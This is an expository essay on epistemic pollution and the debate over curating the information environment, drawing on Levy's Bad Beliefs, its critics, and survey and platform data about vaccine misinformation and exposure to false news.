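# Epistemic pollution and the case for and against curating the information environment

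## The dispute and the concepts it turns on

Social epistemology is the branch of philosophy that studies how people come to know things from and with one another. One of its current disputes concerns false beliefs that persist even when the evidence against them is readily available, and what a society may do about such beliefs besides arguing. One example is the belief that the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine causes autism, on which the science is about as settled as science gets. In November 2025 an expert committee of the World Health Organization (WHO) reviewed 31 studies from the previous fifteen years and found no causal link between vaccines and autism (UN News, 2025, *WHO expert group reaffirms no link between vaccines and autism*). The committee had reached the same conclusion in several earlier reviews between 2002 and 2012.

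KFF (2026), an American health-policy research organisation, surveyed 2,480 US adults in May 2026, and 66 percent had heard or read that the MMR vaccine has been proven to cause autism. Fewer than one in ten called the claim "definitely true", while at least half chose "probably true" or "probably false", so the largest group is unsure. Among parents who had skipped or delayed a recommended childhood vaccine, 57 percent thought the claim definitely or probably true, against 30 percent of parents who had kept up. That gap remained after KFF adjusted for age, education and party. It doesn't show which came first, since a parent who skips a vaccine for some other reason may pick up the belief afterwards. But measles cases in the United States are rising while childhood vaccination rates fall, and a parent's mistake can lead to someone else's child being infected, which helps explain why some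 people want to do more than publish health information.

### Why most beliefs come from other people

People usually argue by presenting evidence, but few of those who correctly believe that vaccines don't cause autism have read any of those 31 studies, and fewer still could find a flaw in the statistics. They believe it because doctors and scientists do.

People normally rely on others for much of what they know. The philosopher John Hardwig opened *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) with a list of things he believed without having the evidence, including that smoking causes lung cancer, that his car kept stalling because the carburettor needed rebuilding, and that mass media threaten democracy. He called the list "virtually endless". He could have gathered the evidence for a few of these beliefs, but nobody has the time or the intellect to do it for all of them. On his view, relying on others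 is therefore the responsible choice, as long as one can be reasonably sure that they know more about the subject.

*Deference* is believing something because a source one trusts believes it. People defer more than most of them notice, even on the meanings of ordinary words. In *Bad Beliefs*, Levy (2022) borrows an old example of the many people who use the words "elm" and "beech" without being able to tell the trees apart, and who rely on somebody else to know the difference. Scientists defer too, because no one person commands all the methods and data that a modern result depends on. Levy, a philosopher who has become the main defender of cleaning up the information environment, also argues that someone who knows only whom to ask can end up with better beliefs than someone who has learned a little of the subject, because the person who asks will change their mind when the experts do.

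But a parent who refuses the MMR vaccine because friends and a favourite broadcaster distrust it is also relying on trusted sources. Levy uses the term *bad belief* for a belief that conflicts with the view of the relevant experts even though the evidence, or at least the fact that the experts hold that view, is publicly available. A false belief isn't necessarily bad in this sense. Levy is an atheist and thinks every religion false, but does not count religious belief as bad, since a thoughtful person who knows the arguments can reasonably end up religious. Levy argues, contentiously, that people mostly arrive at bad beliefs the same way they arrive at good ones, by sensible deference, and go wrong because their sources are unreliable. Critics find this too generous, because the parent usually knows that most doctors disagree, and it is unclear why it would be rational to trust one's own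 circle over them.

### Two friends and a restaurant bill

A distinction between two kinds of evidence underlies this disagreement. *First-order evidence* bears directly on whether a claim is true. For the autism claim, this would be the rates of autism among vaccinated and unvaccinated children. *Higher-order evidence* is evidence about what the evidence supports, or about how well someone has judged it. The WHO committee's verdict is higher-order evidence for anyone who has not read the studies.

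The standard illustration comes from Christensen (2007), *Epistemology of Disagreement*. Five people finish dinner and agree to add a 20 percent tip and split the total evenly. Two of them, here called Ana and Ben, work out the shares in their heads. Ana is confident that each person owes $43. Ben, who is equally good at arithmetic and has seen the same bill, is confident that it is $45. The first-order evidence is the total on the bill and the rules of arithmetic, and Ben's answer doesn't change it. His answer shows Ana that at least one of them has made a mistake, though not what the mistake was, and she has no reason to assume that it was Ben's.

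Suppose Ana and Ben each get sums like this right nine times in ten, make mistakes independently, and never give the same wrong answer. Before Ben speaks, Ana should be 90 percent confident in her answer. Their answers will conflict if only she is right (0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09), if only he is right (also 0.09), or if both are wrong (0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01). If they do conflict, her confidence should fall to 0.09 / 0.19, or about 47 percent, and she should check the sum with a calculator. If Ben had also said $43, she could have been almost sure, because they would be very unlikely to make the same mistake.

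The number of people who disagree and their competence also matter. A lone dissenter at a table of eight should have very little confidence left. But nobody should doubt that two and two make four because one person at the table denies it, and a climate scientist need not lose confidence because many untrained people call global warming a hoax.

Most philosophers accept the verdict on the bill but disagree about how far to extend it. If every disagreement required the same drop in confidence, people would have to stop being confident in nearly all their political and moral views. This objection is called the problem of spinelessness. One reply is to count dissent only from people with exactly the same evidence and abilities. Levy thinks this excludes too much, because dissent from someone slightly less likely than Ana to be right is still some evidence that Ana has made a mistake.

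Philosophers define higher-order evidence differently. Christensen told 3:16 AM, a philosophy magazine, that people have used the term in several incompatible ways, and he now reserves it for evidence that works by bearing on the reliability of one's own thinking. Some would class an expert's word as first-order evidence, much like a thermometer reading. The broad usage suits this dispute because it covers what laypeople rely on: a doctor's qualifications, a journal's reputation, a neighbour's worry, the apparent agreement of everyone nearby. Any one of these signs is often easier to fake than a body of research. *Epistemic pollution* means features of the environment, including faked expertise, that make it hard to tell reliable sources from unreliable ones.

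### The environment, and who arranges it

A person's *epistemic environment* consists of the sources, institutions, cues and other people from which they form beliefs. Besides the messages in circulation, it includes, for example, a trusted family doctor, a university's name on a press release and the order in which a search engine lists its results.

Amico-Korby, Harrell and Danks (2024) argue in *Environmental epistemology* that an environment itself can be good or bad, apart from the people in it. A house without a bathroom is a bad house for anyone who might live there, even if lightning destroyed the bathroom and the builder did nothing wrong. In the same way, they argue, a critic who complains that Facebook makes it easy for conspiracy theories to spread need not be accusing any user of irrationality or any engineer of malice. Policymakers can therefore consider a repair without first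 finding someone to blame, though whether a given repair would work is a separate question.

*Curation* means deliberately shaping what information people encounter, how prominent it is and which signs of credibility it carries. Editors, librarians and peer reviewers have always done it. The dispute is over how much further curation should go and who should do it.

Curators most often target *misinformation*, which is false or misleading information, whatever the motive of the person who passes it on. *Disinformation* is the part that people spread knowing it to be false or misleading. If a frightened parent and a salesman who knows it is false both post the same false claim about the MMR vaccine, only the salesman is spreading disinformation. Because motives are hard to determine, most practical measures focus on the content.

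"Misleading" is harder to apply than "false". In November 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) rewrote its web page on vaccines and autism (Axios, 2025). The CDC now described the statement that vaccines do not cause autism as "not an evidence-based claim", on the ground that research had not ruled out a link. Taken literally, that reason is hard to refute, since no set of studies can rule out every effect, however small. But it would apply equally well to any vaccine and any disease, and a reader who doesn't notice this will think the question is open.

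### From correction to prohibition

The available measures range roughly from mild to severe. They differ in who applies them and in what they leave people free to read and say.

| Measure | Who usually applies it | What the audience can still read | What the speaker can still say |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding good information | Journalists, fact-checkers, health agencies, schools | Everything, plus the correction | Everything |
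| Labels | Social media platforms, often with outside fact-checkers or volunteer users | The post, with a warning or context beside it | Everything, with the label attached |
| Nudges | Platforms, governments, anyone who designs a page or a form | Everything, in a different order or after a prompt | Everything, perhaps after a prompt to think again |
| Demotion | Platforms and search engines | The post, if they go looking for it | Everything, to a smaller audience |
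| Removal | Platforms, sometimes at a government's request | The same claim elsewhere | The same claim elsewhere, and other things on the same platform |
| Account bans | Platforms | The speaker's words elsewhere | Nothing on that platform under that account |
| No-platforming | Universities, student societies, conference organisers, broadcasters | The speaker's books, posts and other talks | Everything, except from that stage |
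| Legal prohibition | Legislatures, through police, regulators and courts | Whatever circulates abroad or illegally | Nothing the law covers, without risking a penalty |

Adding information is the measure that almost nobody opposes. In September 2026 the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., gave the keynote at a conference of Children's Health Defense, the anti-vaccine organisation he used to lead. *FactChecking RFK Jr.’s Children’s Health Defense Keynote* (McDonald, Yandell and Cuno-Booth, 2026), published on FactCheck.org, then listed his false and misleading claims. The list did not reduce Kennedy's audience, and anyone could read both the speech and the list.

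Labels and nudges also leave the content in place, but they act at the moment of reading or choosing. A *nudge* is a change in how options or information are presented that steers people without forbidding anything. For example, a platform might ask users whether they want to read an article before sharing it, or a health website might put the WHO review at the top of the page. *Demotion* means showing a post to fewer people without deleting it. It also forbids nothing, but the post's author may never find out, which makes demotion harder to contest than removal.

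The table's order also fails to hold in other cases. *No-platforming* means refusing or withdrawing a speaking opportunity because of the speaker's views. A famous author who is no-platformed loses one evening at one university, while a little-known campaigner banned from the platform where they have all their followers may lose nearly their whole audience. Legal prohibition differs from the other measures because the speaker cannot legally make the claim elsewhere in the same country. Germany, for instance, makes public denial of the Holocaust a crime.

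### Three questions

People who argue about these measures often conflate three questions that have separate answers: whether a measure reduces false belief, whether it is permissible or wrongs the people whose reading or speech it affects, and who may apply it.

Whether a measure works and whether it is right are separate questions. A government that secretly opened the post and destroyed every anti-vaccine letter might well change some minds, but it would still be wrong to do so. A leaflet that nobody picks up is harmless but useless. Effectiveness is also easy to misjudge, because a platform can cut the number of people who see a claim without changing what any of them believes. Levy keeps the questions separate, arguing that well-designed nudges respect people as reasoners while granting that it is legitimate to worry about whom to trust with them.

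Recent American history shows why the question of who decides needs its own answer. Suppose that early in 2025 a platform had begun demoting any post about vaccines that contradicted the CDC. The rule would have demoted posts claiming that vaccines cause autism until 19 November, when the CDC changed its position, and from then on it would have demoted posts stating flatly that they don't. Demotion would have been equally effective before and after the change. In August 2026 President Trump ordered a reduction in the vaccines recommended for children and publicly blamed the shots for rising autism, although *Kennedy’s Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls* (Seitz and Armour, 2026) reported that Kennedy's own research had produced no evidence of a link. It has also become harder for the public to defer to official bodies, now that they contradict one another. Americans are more likely to accept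 guidance on vaccine safety from the American Medical Association, a doctors' organisation, than from the CDC, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Americans more likely to accept guidance from AMA than CDC*.

Epistemic environmentalists, such as Levy, hold that changing the information environment improves beliefs more than training individual reasoners does. Epistemic paternalists think it is sometimes right to interfere with someone's inquiry without consulting them, to improve their beliefs. Critics concerned with autonomy object that nudges, removals and bans treat adults as unfit to judge for themselves. Others accept some curation in principle but expect the power to curate to end up with people who misuse it. Sceptics who argue on empirical grounds think misinformation causes less false belief than its critics suppose, so suppressing it can achieve only a little. Some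 would rather answer false claims openly and give people better reason to trust reliable institutions.

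## What epistemic pollution is and how it produces false beliefs

Suppose a parent hears one doctor say that the MMR vaccine is safe and another say that it causes autism. The parent can't check the studies, so they have to decide which doctor to believe. Philosophers call this the novice-expert problem, and several think ordinary people can usually solve it by looking for signs of real expertise. Levy thinks they usually can't, because other people have learned to fake those signs.

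### Faked expertise and degraded environments

Levy considers an environment epistemically polluted when the cues people use to recognise expertise no longer match who has it. Some people then trust sources that don't deserve it, and because everybody knows that some sources fake these cues, people also lose some of their trust in sources that do deserve it.

He takes his leading case from *Merchants of Doubt*, a history by Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway. In the 1950s the tobacco companies faced compelling evidence that smoking causes cancer. They made little effort to refute it and instead tried to confuse the public about whom to believe. A 1969 industry memo included the line "Doubt is our product." Other industries and campaigners later used the same methods against the science of ozone depletion, acid rain and climate change.

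Pollution doesn't have to be deliberate. Universities have a financial reason to overstate the expertise of their staff, and one in Malaysia urged its academics to cite one another to raise their citation counts. Journals prefer positive results to negative ones, which makes treatments look better in print than they are. Some people who set up rival institutes sincerely believe that theirs is the honest one. Levy counts all of this as pollution because of its effect on the cues, whatever anyone intended.

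*Fake news, relevant alternatives, and the degradation of our epistemic environment* (Blake-Turner, 2020) uses a wider concept than Levy's. It counts as part of a community's epistemic environment everything that affects whether its members are in a position to know things, including their instruments and concepts. The environment degrades when knowledge becomes harder to get. A town without microscopes is a bad place to learn about bacteria, but it isn't polluted in Levy's sense, because nobody there is faking anything.

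Blake-Turner also argues that fake news can damage the knowledge of people who don't believe it. On the theory he uses, someone knows a thing only if their evidence rules out all the relevant alternatives. For example, a detective has narrowed the suspects in a murder to the butler, the valet and the gardener. Witnesses clear the valet and the gardener, so the detective knows that the butler did it. Then somebody mentions that the butler has a twin sister. The witnesses couldn't have told the twins apart, so the detective no longer knows that the butler did it, although the evidence hasn't changed.

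His real-life example is a post that circulated in 2018 and falsely claimed that the American football player Tim Tebow had knelt during the national anthem in 2012 to protest against abortion. Before seeing it, a fan might have known that Colin Kaepernick, in 2016, was the first quarterback to kneel in protest. After seeing it, the fan may think the post is probably nonsense but can't rule it out, and so no longer knows that Kaepernick was first.

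This makes knowledge look very fragile. A stranger at a bus station could apparently destroy someone's knowledge that Barack Obama was born in the United States by announcing that Obama was born in Argentina. Blake-Turner replies that most people have plenty of evidence against the stranger, since reputable investigators have debunked such stories, and that someone with no such evidence really does lose the knowledge. That reply won't satisfy everyone, but his other worry doesn't depend on the theory. People who meet a lot of fake news may become slower to believe anyone, including honest witnesses, which makes the environment worse even if their caution is sensible. He says he knew of only anecdotal evidence that fake news reduces confidence in this way. In *Real Fakes*, Harris (2022) similarly argues that fakes can threaten knowledge simply because an environment tends to contain them.

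### Cases that test the definition

An honest mistake does not by itself make an expert a polluter. Experts are sometimes wrong, but their qualifications are still a good guide to who is usually right. Blake-Turner's definition of fake news also excludes good-faith errors. However, other people can turn an honest error into pollution, as happened with the soil scientist Edward Krug.

In 1983 Krug argued that changes in soil acidity came mainly from natural processes and not from acid rain. Other scientists soon showed that acid rain outweighed those processes. Opponents of pollution controls still promoted Krug's argument, which reached *Reason* magazine and the television programme *60 Minutes*. In 1990 National Public Radio reported a scientific consensus that the issue was complicated. The false impression that the field was still divided misled even Oreskes, who later wrote the history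 of the affair with Conway. She admits that she used Krug's arguments to teach students "both sides" of the debate when she taught earth science at Dartmouth College in the early 1990s. The pollutant was this false impression rather than Krug's hypothesis, since proposing hypotheses that turn out wrong is an ordinary part of science.

In a hyped press release, the scientists and the result are real, but the release exaggerates how much the result matters. Levy counts this as pollution too, because readers who see each month's breakthrough overturn the last one reasonably conclude that no finding deserves much trust. A definition of epistemic pollution that covered only impostors would therefore be too narrow.

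Satire copies the form of a news report, and its writers know that the story is false. On Blake-Turner's definition it still isn't fake news, because the writers don't mean to deceive anyone. If effects are what count, whether satire is a pollutant depends on where people read it. Readers of a well-known satirical website know it is satire, but someone who gets a screenshot without the site's name may not, and for that person the story is a pollutant. The sites that gave fake news its name, by contrast, resembled real news outlets in their names, web addresses and page designs (Weatherall and O'Connor 2023).

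True stories chosen to mislead are the hardest case. Dutilh Novaes (2023), in *The (higher-order) evidential significance of attention and trust*, gives the example of media that report relentlessly on crimes by immigrants although such crimes are rare. Every report may be accurate, yet the audience comes to believe, falsely, that immigrants are especially prone to crime. This counts as pollution only if a reliable source must give a fair overall picture as well as make true statements.

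That wider standard seems right, since otherwise a propagandist could avoid the charge of polluting just by never lying. But all newspapers select what to report, and they report rare events partly because they are rare, so under this standard nearly every outlet pollutes a little. Anyone with the job of cleaning up would then have a great deal of discretion about where to start.

### How each sign of expertise can mislead

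Philosophers who think novices can identify experts recommend looking at credentials, track record, skill in argument, intellectual honesty and agreement with other experts. Levy grants that these are the right signs and that ordinary people know them, but argues that each is now easy to imitate or hard to interpret.

Credentials include degrees, publications and membership of professional bodies. Climate change deniers set up a Nongovernmental International Panel on Climate Change, whose reports had the same format and section headings as those of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science. A small group of conservative doctors founded the American College of Pediatricians. When it condemned gender reassignment surgery, many people took the statement for the view of the whole profession, although the main body, the American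 Academy of Pediatrics, viewed the surgery much more favourably. Levy objects to the impression that the doctors spoke for paediatricians in general, though they were entitled to found a society and to hold that opinion.

Journals are just as easy to copy. Drug companies worked with Elsevier, one of the largest academic publishers, to produce promotional material that looked like peer-reviewed journals. This gave the research unearned prestige, and once the deception came out, it made real journals look less trustworthy. Predatory publishers will print poor research for a fee. A parent following up a citation is much less able than an academic to tell which journals are sound, and even academics can't always do so. The librarian Jeffrey Beall, who kept a widely used list of questionable publishers, controversially added Frontiers, one of whose journals had published an article questioning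 the link between HIV and AIDS. Levy, who has published with Frontiers, thinks that most of its journals are legitimate.

An expert's track record is useful when outsiders can check the predictions. In 2003 the columnist Charles Krauthammer, who had supported the invasion of Iraq, wrote that his side would have a credibility problem if nobody found weapons of mass destruction within five months, and nobody did. But few predictions are that clear. Climate scientists can point out that temperatures have risen along with carbon dioxide, as they predicted, and deniers answer that the scientists tampered with the temperature data. To settle that dispute, a layperson has to judge the scientists' expertise, which is what the track record was supposed to establish.

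People can become skilled at argument by practising debate. Some creationists make so many points so quickly that their opponent can answer only a few, a technique known as the Gish gallop after one of its specialists. Some opponents of the consensus have real expertise. Levy gives the example of Judith Curry, a climate scientist with a solid publication record who casts doubt on mainstream findings, and says that assessing her claims is "far beyond my capacities". He finds the replies to her more convincing, but suspects that this is partly because they come from his own side.

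Honest experts share their data, declare their interests and withdraw claims that others have refuted, but the two sides of a dispute disagree about which claims have been refuted. Andrew Wakefield's 1998 paper started the scare over the MMR vaccine. Investigators later found undisclosed conflicts of interest and suppressed data, the journal retracted the paper, and the British medical authorities struck him off the medical register. People who trust those institutions will see dishonesty, while people who distrust them can see the profession punishing a brave dissenter.

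Climate change deniers have their own apparent proof of fraud. In 2009 hackers stole emails from climate researchers at the University of East Anglia, one of whom had mentioned a "trick" to "hide the decline". Three inquiries found no scientific misconduct, but deniers dismissed those as fraudulent too. Some suspicion of research is fair, which makes the problem worse. Drug companies have paid prominent doctors to sign papers that company staff wrote, or at least did most of the work on.

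The last sign, consensus, is the one Levy gives the most weight. But a field will also appear to agree if it refuses doctorates to dissenters or won't publish them. The biologist Michael Behe promotes intelligent design, and his own department posted a notice disowning it. It would do that whether his claims were weak or scientists were uniting against a dissenter. The suspicion that they are uniting against a dissenter isn't always absurd. Doctors once agreed that acid and stress caused most stomach ulcers, and some supported fines for people who advocated a bacterial cause, but the bacterial theory was right.

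The philosopher Eric Winsberg is more hopeful. He thinks laypeople can tell that the consensus on climate change is sound from how scientists reached it, since many disciplines check one another, the IPCC reviews the results and well-funded opponents look for mistakes. Levy replies that climate denial has its own disciplines, review panel and critics. He concedes that the imitation has nothing like the depth of the original, but says he knows this only because people he trusts have told him.

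This concession is important because a report's format is easy to copy, but decades of work by thousands of scientists are hard to fake. The signs therefore still carry a lot of information for anyone who knows how to read them. Levy argues that reading them requires already trusting the right people, and that readers of philosophy books, who tend to have learned at home and at university which sources to trust, easily mistake this good fortune for good judgment.

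### Misleading people with genuine studies

The tobacco companies spent millions on university research, and much of it was sound. Some of it drew attention away from cigarettes by studying real but rare causes of lung cancer, such as indoor pollution. The philosophers James Weatherall and Cailin O'Connor, with Justin Bruner, built a mathematical model of a related tactic called selective sharing, in which a propagandist passes on only the genuine studies that happen to support a false conclusion.

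In the model, scientists test a new treatment against an old one whose success rate everyone knows. They share their results and adjust their confidence as the evidence comes in. Policymakers run no tests and rely on the results that reach them, including a selection of real results from the propagandist. The scientists can settle on the truth while the policymakers grow increasingly confident of the opposite. According to Levy, this can happen even when the policymakers also hear directly from scientists who represent the consensus.

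Suppose the old treatment works for 50 percent of patients and the new one for 55 percent. Chance alone will make the new treatment look worse than the old one in some honest trials, and this will happen more often in smaller trials. The table shows the expected results for 1,000 patients who receive the new treatment.

| | Trials of 10 patients | Trials of 100 patients |
|---|---|---|
| Number of trials | 100 | 10 |
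| Chance that a trial shows success below half | about 26% | about 13% |
| Misleading trials to expect | about 26 | one or two |
| Average success rate in the misleading trials | about 35% | about 47% |

Suppose a policymaker starts out thinking it equally likely that the new treatment works 55 percent of the time or 45 percent of the time. The propagandist sends the 26 misleading small trials, in which about 91 of 260 patients got better. If the policymaker takes these for a fair sample, the odds that the new treatment is worse, when it is actually better, come to about six million to one. One typical misleading trial of 100 patients would bring the odds only to about three to one. This is why, as Levy notes, a propagandist with a research budget does better to fund many small studies than a few large ones.

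Evidence from honest scientists corrects the policymaker's belief slowly, because an ordinary trial of ten patients favours the better treatment only slightly. The policymaker would need to see about 78 such trials to return to even odds. They would not be misled if they saw all 100 trials or knew that the sender had chosen which ones to share. Someone who received 26 tiny trials from a tobacco company, all with the same result, would have good reason to ask about the others.

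### Whether misled people are rational

Levy set out to write a book blaming bad beliefs on failures of reason, but changed his mind during the pandemic lockdowns. He now compares people with bad beliefs to a tourist who gets lost because pranksters have altered the tourist office's map. The tourist read the map correctly and had no reason to distrust it.

His argument builds on the case for deference. Laypeople have to choose whom to defer to, and they reasonably judge by apparent competence, apparent goodwill and how many others agree. In a polluted environment, those signs can point to unreliable sources. A person who follows them is responding correctly to misleading evidence and is therefore rational, like the policymaker who accepts the 26 trials.

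Several philosophers accept much of what Levy says about the environment but reject this conclusion. Alex Worsnip, who reviewed the book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, agrees that novices can't easily identify experts, but points out that many climate change deniers know that large numbers of people disagree with them. Levy therefore has to explain why it is rational for people to give so much more weight to their own side. He answers that people who share our values are less likely to exploit us. Worsnip replies that people on our own side exploit us too, and that an honest friend can be badly informed. Which side a person is on also depends on the family they were born into, which has no bearing on which sources are reliable.

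Worsnip thinks that a person who can't tell which experts to believe should suspend judgment. Pollution might then make it rational to suspend judgment about whether vaccines are safe, but not to believe that they cause autism. In *Against Radical Epistemic Environmentalism*, Simpson and Handfield (2025) also deny that uncritical deference to authority is rational.

Part of Levy's *Response to Commentators*, though written to answer other critics, bears on Worsnip's challenge. Levy argues that an ordinary conservative who dismisses climate change isn't just copying her neighbours. She hears from politicians and news outlets that she has reason to think are in touch with real experts, and she would become less confident if people she trusted began to disagree. This explains why she gives some weight to her own side, but not why she should give so little to the far larger number of experts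 on the other side. On that point, Worsnip seems to have the stronger argument.

The many unsure answers in the KFF survey also fit Worsnip's view in one respect, since people whom pollution had left doubtful would answer in roughly that way. Levy also argues, in *It's Our Epistemic Environment, Not Our Attitude Toward Truth, That Matters* (2023), that there are fewer convinced believers than surveys suggest. Worsnip adds that people can favour a cleaner environment without accepting the claim about rationality, since it could help irrational people too.

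Another objection is that some of the processes behind bad beliefs are not responses to evidence. Gadsby, in *Bad Beliefs: Automaticity, Arationality, and Intervention*, calls such processes arational, meaning neither rational nor irrational. For example, people rate a statement as more likely to be true if they have seen it before. This *illusory truth effect* persists even when the statement carries a fact-checker's warning or conflicts with the reader's politics. Gadsby argues that if people were deferring to trusted sources, the warning or the political conflict should cancel the effect.

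Gadsby also describes experiments in which participants prepared to defend or prosecute an imaginary man accused of embezzlement. Those assigned to the defence came to think better of his character and were more inclined to believe him innocent. They had only prepared to play a game in which they would press a key when the right word appeared, and hadn't made any arguments. Gadsby proposes testing whether people treat a cue as evidence by telling them that it is random. For example, an employer could say it had picked the default pension contribution by chance. If employees still moved towards the default, they weren't treating it as a recommendation.

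Levy has little confidence in some of the older experiments that Gadsby cites, which used small samples. He accepts the illusory truth effect but considers it fairly rational, because a claim that many sources make is more likely to be true, and familiarity is a rough sign of how many sources there are. Dutilh Novaes disputes this inference because many sources are good evidence only if they are independent, and online they often repeat one another. Levy allows that the embezzlement experiments may show an arational process, but he isn't sure that the norms of reasoning apply to such shifts at all. He predicts that people will be discerning in tests like Gadsby's if the information matters to them.

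Murphy-Hollies and Caporuscio (2023), in *What is left of irrationality?*, object that Levy's account leaves out the individual believer and makes being rational a matter of luck. Indigenous Americans traditionally cooked maize with ash or lime, which protected them from pellagra, a disease caused by niacin deficiency. They did well to follow custom without understanding it, while Europeans who followed their own custom fell ill. Someone had to question the European way of cooking. Levy advises copying customs that carry deep cultural knowledge and innovating only with shallower ones, but the two critics reply that this just raises the question of how to tell them apart.

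They also think that people choose whom to trust partly based on how they see themselves. A left-leaning scientist who moves to a town where everyone calls climate change a hoax won't come to believe it's a hoax. Flat-earthers usually know what scientists say and reject it because it is the official view. If so, marking the expert consensus more clearly would only show such people what to reject. Levy accepts that people are lucky to be surrounded by reliable sources, and says they should innovate only in their own areas of expertise. He expects the scientist's beliefs to shift gradually if she makes friends in the town, because the opinions of people one respects are evidence. These examples are all hypothetical, so they can't establish how often people reject a view because experts hold it.

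Dan Williams, another philosopher, thinks people are good at judging whom to believe, checking for competence, goodwill and independence. He uses incentives to explain why they still form bad beliefs. One voter's mistake about climate change has almost no effect on the climate, but holding an opinion their friends reject can lose the voter those friends. When people have little to lose by being wrong and a strong reason to be biased, they believe what suits them. In 2022 Williams told Nautilus, a science magazine, that for the most part people aren't pursuing the truth and being duped, and that they "seek out evidence and arguments" for the view they prefer.

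Levy agrees that people are vigilant, and that it matters when being wrong has few consequences for them, because bad consequences signal that something is wrong. Clever deceivers therefore try to persuade people that the question doesn't matter much. But he denies that reason fails in politics in some special way. He argues that people overestimate how well they understand nearly everything, including uncontroversial things, because they routinely leave the details to others. The conflict with the evidence is just more noticeable in politics.

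Williams also objects that if it is rational to defer to one's community and its authorities, then in a society whose authorities teach white supremacy, most people would be rational to believe it. On this view, reformers such as Mary Wollstonecraft, who rejected the elite view that women were intellectually inferior, would seem to be irrational. Levy accepts the first point. He says extreme ideologies are often rational for the people who hold them because oppression produces evidence that seems to justify it, for instance when oppressors deny people an education and then point to their ignorance. He thinks Wollstonecraft was rational but in an unusual position, because the orthodox opinion rightly carried less weight for her than for most women of her time.

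The effect of any clean-up depends on which of them is right. If people believe false things mainly because the available signs mislead them, removing those signs should change their minds. If Williams is right, many people will look for replacements, and others will have a reason to supply them.

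## How much false belief misinformation causes

Levy and Williams disagree about why people believe false things. Anyone who wants to curate the information environment must also show that misinformation causes enough false belief to justify doing so. Many experts assume that it does. Experts surveyed for the World Economic Forum's 2024 risk report ranked misinformation and disinformation as the greatest short-term global risk, ahead of extreme weather and wars between states. Researchers who study misinformation are more divided. A 2024 commentary in *Nature* called it a "bigger threat to democracy" than people think, Scientific American reported, but another *Nature* article that year concluded that most people rarely see it.

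### Whether survey answers show what people believe

Levy argues that relatively few people hold bizarre beliefs, by which he means beliefs that could be true only if the world were very different in many ways. The belief that vaccines cause autism is bad but not bizarre by this standard, since it is easy to imagine a vaccine with such a side effect. Polls often seem to show that millions of people hold bizarre beliefs. In one, 17 percent of Americans agreed that Satan-worshipping elites who run a child sex ring are trying to control politics and the media. Levy argues that many people who endorse such a belief in a survey are joking, guessing, showing support for their side or playing.

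The blogger Scott Alexander proposed a "lizardman constant", the roughly 4 percent of people who will say yes to a question such as whether lizardmen run the world. Levy doubts that the figure is constant, because young or unpaid respondents probably joke more and absurd questions invite absurd answers. For example, a survey suggested that a significant number of Americans had drunk bleach to protect themselves from COVID-19. Later research, which Harris (2024) describes in *Higher-order misinformation*, found that respondents who claimed to have drunk bleach also claimed to have died of a heart attack.

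Guessing also inflates the numbers. Many people dislike admitting ignorance, so they may say they believe a theory they have never heard of. Fewer people report a belief when they can skip a survey question than when they can choose "don't know".

Cheering for one's side, which researchers call *expressive responding*, is the best documented of the four. Soon after Donald Trump's press secretary falsely claimed a record crowd at his first inauguration, Brian Schaffner and Samantha Luks showed people unlabelled photographs of that crowd and Barack Obama's much larger one and asked which showed more people. Trump voters were more likely than Clinton voters to pick Trump's. The difference was so obvious that hardly any of them can have believed their answer. Better-educated Republicans were more likely to pick the wrong photograph, probably because they recognised the pictures and knew about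 the dispute over crowd size.

Paying people for correct answers also narrows the gap between the parties. It isn't clear why. Some people may stop pretending, while others may think harder and realise they never quite believed what they said. Levy suspects many people are in the second group, because conspiracy theories are fun and people can get lost in them. One theory held that the furniture retailer Wayfair was selling trafficked children, on the evidence that some of its expensive cabinets had girls' names. Levy thinks people who cite evidence like that are mostly playing a game, whether or not they know it.

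These findings apply best to claims that are absurd or that anyone can check by looking. Levy accepts that many people sincerely reject the scientific consensus on climate change, and vaccines look like a similar case. In the KFF survey, people who said they believed the autism claim were more likely to skip or delay vaccines, so the answers were not just noise. Insincere claims can also do harm. Levy says that someone who keeps reading that Democrats are Satanists may never believe it, but may come to suspect that Democrats are up to something.

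### How much misinformation people see

In their *Nature* review of earlier research, *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation*, Budak, Nyhan and colleagues (2024) found little exposure to misinformation. They argue that alarming figures are usually given without the total they should be compared with. Before the 2016 US election, posts by Russian trolls reached as many as 126 million Americans on Facebook, a number that newspapers repeated widely. Those posts made up 0.004 percent of what Americans saw in their news feeds. Americans estimate that 65 percent of the news they see on social media is misinformation.

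The percentages are low partly because people mostly go online for something other than news. Altay, Berriche and Acerbi argue in *Misinformation on Misinformation* that the internet is full of memes and entertainment rather than news of any kind. Researchers also used to rely on likes and shares, which are easier to count than views but give a distorted picture. In one American study, fake news sites received 7 percent of the clicks on links that people had publicly shared at least 100 times, but only 2.5 percent of clicks in representative data.

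The estimates still vary a great deal, mainly because researchers count different things.

| Measurement | What counted as misinformation | Share |
|---|---|---|
| US web browsing around the 2016 election, in the review by Budak and colleagues | Pages on 490 untrustworthy websites | 5.9% of visits to news sites |
| US media use including television, in the same review | Fake news websites | 0.1% of everything people read and watched |
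| Facebook and Instagram in the US, 2020 | Anything from a source that fact-checkers had caught at least twice | 1.1% of what the median user saw on Facebook, 0.1% on Instagram |
| Six platforms in four European countries, October 2025 | Individual posts that fact-checkers judged false or misleading | 25% of posts on selected topics on TikTok, 15% on Facebook, 8% on Instagram, 1% on LinkedIn |

The 2020 figures come from Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues (2026), *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020*, a collaboration between academics and Meta, which owns both platforms. They examined the accounts of all active US adults, about 231 million on Facebook and 200 million on Instagram. The European figures come from *What our second measurement says about misinformation on major platforms in Europe*, by the fact-checking organisation Science Feedback. It sampled 500 posts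 per platform in each country, giving widely viewed posts a greater chance of selection.

The two Facebook figures, 1.1 percent and 15 percent, are more compatible than they look because Science Feedback sampled only posts on topics such as health, the war in Ukraine and national politics. If one post in twenty in a typical feed were on those topics, and 15 percent of those were misleading, misleading posts on those topics would make up less than 1 percent of the feed. The European study is more informative about what people find when they look for health information, and the American one about what most people see while scrolling.

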